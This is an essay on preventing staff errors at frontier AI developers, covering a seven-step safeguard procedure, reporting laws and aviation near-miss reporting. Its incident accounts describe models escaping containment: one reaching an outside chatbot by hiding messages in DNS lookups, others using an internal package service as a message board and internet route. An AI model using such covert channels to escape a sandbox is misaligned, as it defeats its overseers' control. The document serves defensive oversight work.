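The aims of preventing leaks and catching mistakes conflict most over secrecy. A developer can protect an unreleased model by telling few people about it and keeping projects separate. Fewer people can then leak the model, but fewer can notice that its storage folder is public. One compromise is to keep the weights and training methods secret while letting many more employees see the settings, such as who can reach a model, from which network and with which filters. A reviewer doesn't need to know how a model works to spot an open connection. Sharing settings also shows a malicious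 insider where the weak points are, so it suits settings that staff can fix quickly.

Backups create a similar conflict, because a spare copy of a model's weights protects against accidental deletion but is also another copy to steal. Theft is worse than deletion, since the developer can train a lost model again, at great expense, but can't undo a theft. A developer should therefore keep few copies of weights and many copies of logs and ordinary databases.

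### Which steps apply at which stage

The procedure below has seven steps, and Anthropic and OpenAI adopted parts of most of them in 2026. How much each step can help depends on where staff use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's published safeguards, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it can't yet count on a model's training to prevent harm. Once staff start using the model for everyday work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, and from then on it depends more on the model's own behaviour, classifiers and monitoring.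 Checks on isolation therefore protect training and testing much better than they protect ordinary internal use.

### Step 1: List the actions nobody can undo

The list should include publishing weights or source code, copying weights to another organisation's machines, deleting the only copy of something, and giving a model with reduced safeguards a route to the internet. It comes first because it shows which actions need the slower and more expensive checks.

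The list also shows where to put warnings. People stop reading warnings if they see too many. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review (van der Sijs et al.), found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Suppose AI researchers launch 500 jobs a week, two of which are dangerous. If the launch tool asks for confirmation every time, one request in 250 concerns a dangerous job. If it asks only about the 20 jobs that involve something on the list, and both dangerous jobs are among them, one request in ten does.

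Making the list of dangerous actions takes experienced engineers a few days, and they have to revise it whenever the company adds a tool. The usual mistake is leaving something out. 日本時事新聞 reports that before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models wrote files to an internal service for storing software packages and used it as a message board. They also reached the internet through it. Few people would have listed writing a file to that service as a dangerous action.

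A list can also leave out a whole area of work. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers into safeguards work, and paused most new product features. But the company concedes that the effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A developer should therefore go through the list separately for each place where people use its models, including the systems of contractors and testing partners.

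### Step 2: Make the safe setting the default

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems refuse access unless someone has granted it, because people complain when a mistake locks them out but may not notice when it lets a stranger in. Anthropic's blog software and its npm package did the opposite, allowing access unless someone had restricted it.

Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. If an engineer forgets to configure the network for a new job, the job can't reach the internet, and she finds out as soon as it tries to download something. By the end of August 2026, Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than the company intends.

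OpenAI now applies the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons to its internally deployed models by default as it does to the public versions, 日本時事新聞 reports. Employees who use Codex are generally expected to turn on Auto-Review, which assesses risky actions and refers them back to the user. This is a considerable improvement on a general exemption for staff. If Anthropic had used the same default, copying its internal settings to the contractor platform would have copied the bioweapon filters too.

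Safe defaults cause delays, since every legitimate connection or exemption needs a request. They fail when exceptions accumulate. For example, someone opens a connection for one experiment, a colleague copies the settings file, and a year later half the team's jobs have the connection. Exceptions should therefore expire automatically. If a researcher forgets to renew one, the worst result is normally an interrupted experiment.

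### Step 3: Verify isolation before each run

A default describes what the system should do, and only a test can show what it does. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of rules, which it also follows internally:

- Cyber tests run in a sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection goes to the model itself, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox.
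- Someone verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
- The tester asks the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then to try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. If it succeeds, it must stop and report.
- The tester confirms that the task is solvable, because a model that can't complete a task is more likely to go beyond its limits.

Trying to load a web page would probably have revealed the open connection in Irregular's environment, but that test would not catch every fault. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models reached an outside chatbot through the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. A computer that can't open web pages may still be able to send DNS requests, and a program can hide a message in the name it looks up, so a web-page test would probably have missed this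 route. The tester has to try each route separately, including DNS and any internal service that has its own outside connection.

The escape test takes more staff time, because someone has to watch it. A tester as short of time as Irregular will be tempted to reuse last week's result. But a pass applies only to the environment as it was during the test, and anyone could change a setting an hour later. The launch tool should therefore run the connection test at every launch and block the launch unless the environment passes.

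Anthropic also relies on its partners to follow its rules. Asking for a commitment is a reasonable start, but a developer could check compliance better by requiring the test results before turning on model access.

### Step 4: Limit what one action can reach

If an error gets past the earlier steps, the damage depends on how much one person, key or command can affect. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that remains in place even when it isn't needed for current work. OpenAI has also reduced standing access and removed shared services that could connect one workload to another.

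OpenAI now puts three barriers around research models, according to 日本時事新聞. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) separates it from the hardware, and a network boundary cuts off the whole cluster from the internet. The barriers are meant to ensure that no single compromise lets a model reach the internet or other internal networks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company keeps testing them with its strongest models.

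Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) describes a policy for ordinary software called Zero Touch Production, which removes people's direct access to live systems. Every change must come from automation, pass software checks first, or go through an emergency route that leaves an audit record. An engineer who wants to restart a service sends the request to an intermediary program called a safe proxy. The proxy checks that she has permission, obtains a second person's approval if the rules require it, records the request and carries it out. It can also restart machines gradually, so that a bad command affects only a few before anyone notices.

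Google estimates that this policy could have prevented about 13% of the outages it evaluated or made them less severe. That is a substantial gain from one policy, but the estimate is the company's own judgement in hindsight. It also covers outages, not leaks, so it can't be applied directly to exposed weights. The engineers acknowledge that someone has to maintain the proxies, that a broken proxy can stop everyone's work, and that the rules about who may do what can contain mistakes.

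Under a deadline, people will use the emergency route for ordinary work. Banning it would be dangerous, since engineers need it during real emergencies, but the company can count how often each team uses it. If a team uses it every week, the normal route is probably too slow.

Tight limits on one system can also shift work to others. In August 2026, OpenAI moved its Astra models into higher-security environments after finding that they might have critical cyber capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total allocation fell by about 2%. The other models were presumably less dangerous, so the restriction still reduced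 risk. But a developer that tightens controls on its best model should also check the controls on the systems that take over its work.

### Step 5: Require a second person who checks independently

Limiting independent checks to the actions on the list from step 1 saves a lot of staff time. The hypothetical developer with 500 staff, each taking 20 consequential actions a day, would have 10,000 actions to check. At five minutes each, checking them all would take 833 hours a day, or more than 100 full-time reviewers. If only 1% of the actions are on the list, the checks would take just over eight hours a day, about one person's working day.

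The reviewer should check the actual settings rather than rely on the researcher's description of them. If a request describes the sandbox as offline and the target as fictional, the reviewer should run the connection test and search for the target's name before reading the researcher's notes. A reviewer who reads the notes first may look only for evidence that confirms them.

Approval by a colleague often fails under deadline. Two colleagues who regularly approve each other's requests soon learn that refusing one delays both of them. A company can choose reviewers from another team instead. They will be slower and may not understand what they are approving, but they can still answer narrow questions, such as whether a folder is public.

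Software can do some of the checking. Anthropic automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. Automated review is useful for faults the software can recognise and isn't affected by fatigue, but it may be no better than a person at inferring what the researcher meant to do.

### Step 6: Detect and halt

In August 2026, OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so the default when they are unsure is to pause. This rule would have been useful before the Hugging Face breach, when on-call staff saw a warning and let the evaluation continue.

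The system failed in a different way a month later. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that the model's use of DNS triggered an alert about 12 minutes after its first successful query. A staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If OpenAI classed this as a likely violation of a critical boundary, its teams missed their 30-minute limit by about two hours. Improving detection would not have helped much, because it had already worked well.

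By November, OpenAI was running frontier training without live internet access and had set its monitoring to stop a job automatically if the model got online. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system acts on the machines that run the model, so it works even if the researcher's program has no stop function. It also stops model output if Control Room breaks down. This is safer, but it means a fault in one system can interrupt research across the company.

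The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor decides to stop. In September, the delay before that point included the 12 minutes until the alert. The amount of work done during a delay also depends on the number of agents. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. That many agents do 2,000 agent-hours of work in 12 minutes and 97 in 35 seconds.

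Halting is also too slow for a single destructive command, like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, so such commands need to be blocked before they run. Anthropic has built a classifier for its test environments that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a modified version in its higher-risk training environments, designed to avoid teaching the model to evade the classifier.

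OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Monitoring also burdens staff, because each false alarm can interrupt an expensive run. Staff who have stopped several runs for nothing will more readily dismiss the next alert as false, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did with correct warnings about training environments. A developer can test for this by occasionally triggering a harmless but real violation and seeing whether anyone stops it.

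### Step 7: Restore

Restoring means returning systems to a known good state and dealing with anything the error changed outside the company. After a faulty training run, staff can go back to an earlier saved version of the model. OpenAI went further after the September incident, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run with more work on alignment. This wastes computing power, but it avoids building on a model that has learned to look for ways to escape containment.

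Investigating an incident adds to its cost. Outside experts cited in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) estimated that OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used $4 million to $15 million of computing power. OpenAI has not published a total.

Restoration often fails because nobody has practised it. A team may discover during an emergency that its backup is incomplete or contains the same wrong setting that caused the problem. Pressure to resume work is another danger. Anthropic set strict criteria that its reassigned teams had to meet before returning to their earlier work, and kept some high-risk training environments paused until someone could review them by hand. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and blocked the DNS route in two independent layers. It is sensible to set the conditions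 for restarting in advance, because the people who want to restart will otherwise choose them under pressure.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to test an unreleased model's hacking ability, with its cyber filters off, in a testing partner's environment. It is six o'clock on Friday and the results are due on Monday. For each step, the table gives one error that the step would catch.

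| Step | What goes wrong | How the step catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List | To save time, she plans to copy the weights to the partner's machines | The launch tool finds this on the list and refuses, so the partner has to use the model remotely |
| 2. Default | She reuses an old settings file and leaves the logging line blank | Blank means that logging is on |
| 3. Verify | The partner calls the environment sealed, but DNS requests can get out | The connection test gets an outside reply, and the tool won't start the run |
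| 4. Limit | She types 10,000 runs instead of 1,000 | Only ten runs start, and she sees the planned total before releasing the rest |
| 5. Second person | The fictional target has the same name as a real company | The reviewer searches for the name himself and finds the company's website |
| 6. Detect and halt | At midnight, an engineer at the partner opens a connection for another customer | The monitor sees outside traffic and stops the runs |
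| 7. Restore | Before the halt, the model has created an account on a real website | Staff close the account, tell the site's owner and rebuild the environment from a clean copy |

The first five steps miss the midnight error even if everyone follows them, because the environment was still sealed when they checked it. If the monitor had to wait for the researcher to wake up and approve the halt, the model could be online for eight hours.

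Suppose the connection test takes five minutes, the review takes 20 and the first ten runs take an hour. The researcher will probably accept losing about an hour and a half of a test that lasts all weekend. She will be less willing to wait if the only qualified reviewer has gone home for the day, so the developer needs a reviewer on call, as it would for an outage.

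## Judging whether a developer's evidence covers error

Even if a developer's account of internal-use risk is accurate about its employees' intentions, a regulator, auditor or board member may learn nothing from it about how often those employees make serious mistakes. The laws on such accounts are new and mostly let the developer decide whether to discuss error.

### What the rules require on internal use

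California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier models, in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

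The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In both states, the framework must cover how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines that word. Regulators also get summaries rather than the underlying test data, and neither law provides for independent verification. A summary that discussed only malicious insiders might therefore satisfy the law, and the regulator could not easily tell that it left out error.

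The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, is voluntary. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Code defines "insider threats" as hostile operations by people or AI systems with inside access, "and/or accidental model leakage". This is the clearest recognition of staff error in the three texts, but it covers only leaks, not errors such as turning off a filter or connecting a test environment to the internet. Developers also don't have to give the EU a detailed report on a model until they put it on the market. Kwon and Casper note that while a model is in internal use only, the main document is the developer's general framework.

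### Which errors a developer must report

California defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon, evading control, or acting without meaningful oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. No human has to intend the harm, but those crimes generally require intent, so the definition may exclude a disaster that neither a person nor the model intended. For example, if an agent shut down a hospital network because it mistook it for a test copy, that would be hard to call theft or a cyberattack.

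The duty to report incidents is narrower still. A "critical safety incident" means one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

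Until an incident harms someone, the developer has to report it only if it involves deception. If an employee accidentally published a model's weights, for example, the developer would not have to report it unless harm followed.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that, to address opposition, legislators limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". They also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030 and made assessments of internal use confidential.

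New York made a similar change. An earlier draft on the New York State Senate's website counted the "inadvertent release" of weights and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls as incidents if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The version that the law firm Willkie (2025) summarised that July kept this test. The governor then negotiated an amendment, which she signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the test with California's definition. New York requires reports within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days, but of the same few incidents.

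The EU Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. After a near miss, a developer may have to update its report on a model, but it does not have to file a separate incident report. It must file one for a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

The table applies a plain reading of each text to four errors like those of 2025 and 2026.

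| Error, with no known injury | California, and New York as amended | Earlier New York draft | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff publish a model's weights and strangers download them | No report | Report, if it shows increased risk | Probably a report within five days |
| A setting turns off bioweapon filters for contractors | No report | Probably a report, if it shows increased risk | Probably a near miss |
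| A model breaks into a real company during a test | No report, unless the model also deceived its developer | Probably a report, if it shows increased risk | A report, if the breach is serious |
| A leaked key opens unreleased models | No report | Report, if someone used the key and it shows increased risk | Probably a near miss |

The threshold is practical because a regulator that received a report of every misconfiguration would struggle to find the important ones. But a developer could repeatedly come close to disaster for years without sending any incident reports to a regulator in California or New York. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) avoids this problem by counting near misses as incidents, although it notes that "AI incident" had no agreed definition as of July 2025.

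### The standard proposed by Delaney and colleagues

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide in April 2026 to give developers one reporting standard for all three sets of rules. The guide divides internal risk into autonomous AI misbehaviour and insider threats, and neither has a separate category for honest error.

The guide's part on AI misbehaviour excludes bugs and failures of ability, because in those cases the model is not pursuing a goal of its own. Its part on insiders is about deliberate harm, so neither part covers an engineer who leaves a sandbox open to the internet. The guide says that greater capabilities bring greater potential for "both accidental and intentional harm", but its categories focus on intentional harm.

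The guide still covers some evidence of error. It recommends that developers report security violations regardless of intent, any breaches and how they handled them, and how much model-written code goes into live systems without human review. It mentions Anthropic's accidental exposure of models' reasoning to graders only in a footnote about whether training has made that reasoning harder to monitor. An assessor would also want to know why the error happened more than once.

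The guide's rules on timing could also miss errors. A bug fix or a new system prompt does not by itself bring an assessed model back into scope. This keeps the paperwork manageable, but it was a setting, not a new model, that left Anthropic's contractors without bioweapon filters. A serious incident should prompt a new safety case, but that helps only after someone notices the incident.

Delaney and colleagues say they focus on "intentional or goal-directed risks", so this is a limit of scope rather than a mistake. But a developer could complete every part of the template and appear to have covered all internal risk. A regulator could fix this by adding a section on error. The section would leave out motive and cover how often serious errors happen, how much one error can affect, how soon anyone notices and whether staff can undo the damage. Until then, an assessor can raise the question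 of error under the guide's requirement that reports present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions.

### The disclosures proposed by Charnock and colleagues

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosures about the capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance of any model that does sensitive work inside the developer, even if the public can use it too. This scope suits error better than one limited to unreleased models, because an employee can damage a training run as easily with a public coding agent as with an unreleased one.

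Several of their questions bear directly on error. They cover what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, how long models run without human steering, how staff report incidents, and whether the company reviews its practices afterwards. These are more useful than questions about background checks, but the answers would mostly describe the process rather than its results.

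An assessor needs to know both what share of changes a developer reviews and what share of the serious errors in those changes its reviewers catch. Suppose one developer reviews every change and catches 30% of serious errors, while another reviews a random 60% of changes and catches 80% of the serious errors in them. The second developer catches 48% of all serious errors, compared with 30% for the first, even though the first developer's full review coverage looks better in a disclosure.

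### Questions for an assessor

The table lists six questions that a statement about vetting or good intentions can't answer.

| Question | A good answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| How long did each serious fault last before anyone noticed? | Start and discovery dates for every fault, and who or what found it | "We responded within 24 hours of discovery" |
| In what share of runs did someone verify the isolation, filters and logging? | All high-risk runs, with the number that failed the check | "Our policy requires isolation" |
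| How many near misses did staff report, and what changed? | A count, with examples and the resulting repairs | "None" |
| Which faults came back after a repair? | A list, with the reason each repair failed | Each recurrence described as an isolated event |
| What share of deliberately planted errors did reviewers and monitors catch? | A percentage, with the number planted | The number of approvals each change needs |
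| Do these figures include contractors and testing partners? | Yes, with separate figures for each | "Our partners commit to our standards" |

The first question separates detection from response, which developers can easily confuse. Anthropic identified three break-ins within a day of starting its review in July 2026, but the earliest had happened in April. Even honest figures on detection can mislead, because they include only the faults that someone has found. A developer that scans its old training runs for the first time may find several faults that are a year old, and its average detection time will rise even though its monitoring has improved. The assessor should therefore ask what prompted each discovery and give credit for a deliberate search.

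Small samples can also make a developer look better than it is. If reviewers catch all 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be as low as 86%, because at that rate they would catch all 20 about 5% of the time. The planted errors should resemble real ones, since a reviewer who catches misspelt file names may miss an open network route.

Repeat failures are probably the hardest evidence to explain away. Any company can have one leak through bad luck, but a second of the same kind suggests that the first repair did not address the cause.

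An assessor should also test some answers directly. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In a similar exercise for error, an assessor could copy an old settings file into a new project and see whether anything stops the launch.

### Near-miss reporting in aviation

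In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 to fill that gap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for it, but the space agency NASA runs it, so people do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may call the reporter for more detail. They then remove anything that identifies the reporter, send the reporter back the part of the form with their name as proof of submission, and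 add the account to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

The FAA's rules for these reports are a practical form of just culture. They forbid using the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but the reporter can avoid a fine or suspension. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the person sent the report within ten days, and they had no violation on record in the previous five years.

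ASRS is good at revealing hazards but can't measure how common they are. Reporting is voluntary, so an increase in reports may mean more errors or more honest reporting. People are also more likely to file when they fear a penalty, and NASA does not verify most accounts. NASA warns against treating report counts as rates and says they are at best a minimum for the number of events.

An AI developer can partly solve this by comparing voluntary reports with events that software records automatically. Suppose its launch tool blocks 40 unsafe launches in one year, and staff report 10 of them. The next year it blocks 60, and staff report 45. Reports have risen 4.5-fold, but blocked launches have risen by only half. Most of the increase in reports comes from staff reporting 75% of these events instead of 25%, which is an improvement.

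Copying ASRS across the AI industry would be harder. There are only a few frontier developers, so an account of an unusual training method could identify the company even without names. Current laws also protect few of the people who might report. California's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. Legislators removed contractors from those protections, although errors in 2026 involved contractors' platforms and an outside testing company. The EU Code goes somewhat further. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include active internal reporting channels and staff who feel comfortable raising concerns.

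### Does disclosure help attackers or punish candour?

Developers have good reason to keep some of this evidence private, since a list of unfixed faults would help an attacker. Delaney and colleagues recommend sending details of insider safeguards to regulators in a confidential annex. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders.

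But the security argument is much weaker for faults that staff have already fixed. An attacker gains little from learning that a now-closed connection stayed open for three months, while other developers can benefit a lot. For example, OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to find a fault that had also affected OpenAI. A developer that puts all evidence of error in a confidential annex on insider threats would hide this history along with the secrets. It would do better to publish rates, durations and repaired faults, and to tell other customers of the same supplier immediately.

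The worry about punishing candid companies is more serious. Much of what outsiders know about errors inside frontier developers comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, so ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose would favour those that say nothing. Under New York's law, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so reporting a near miss could mean admitting to a violation. The penalties also give developers a reason to write vague frameworks that are hard to break.

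Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring the same figures from every large developer, so that no developer gains an advantage by staying silent. They could also waive penalties for near misses that a developer reports promptly and fixes, while keeping them for concealment and repeated failures. Some unfairness would remain, because newspapers and investors may still react badly to honest reporting. Until such rules exist, an assessor should treat a developer's report of no near misses as missing evidence rather than a good result.
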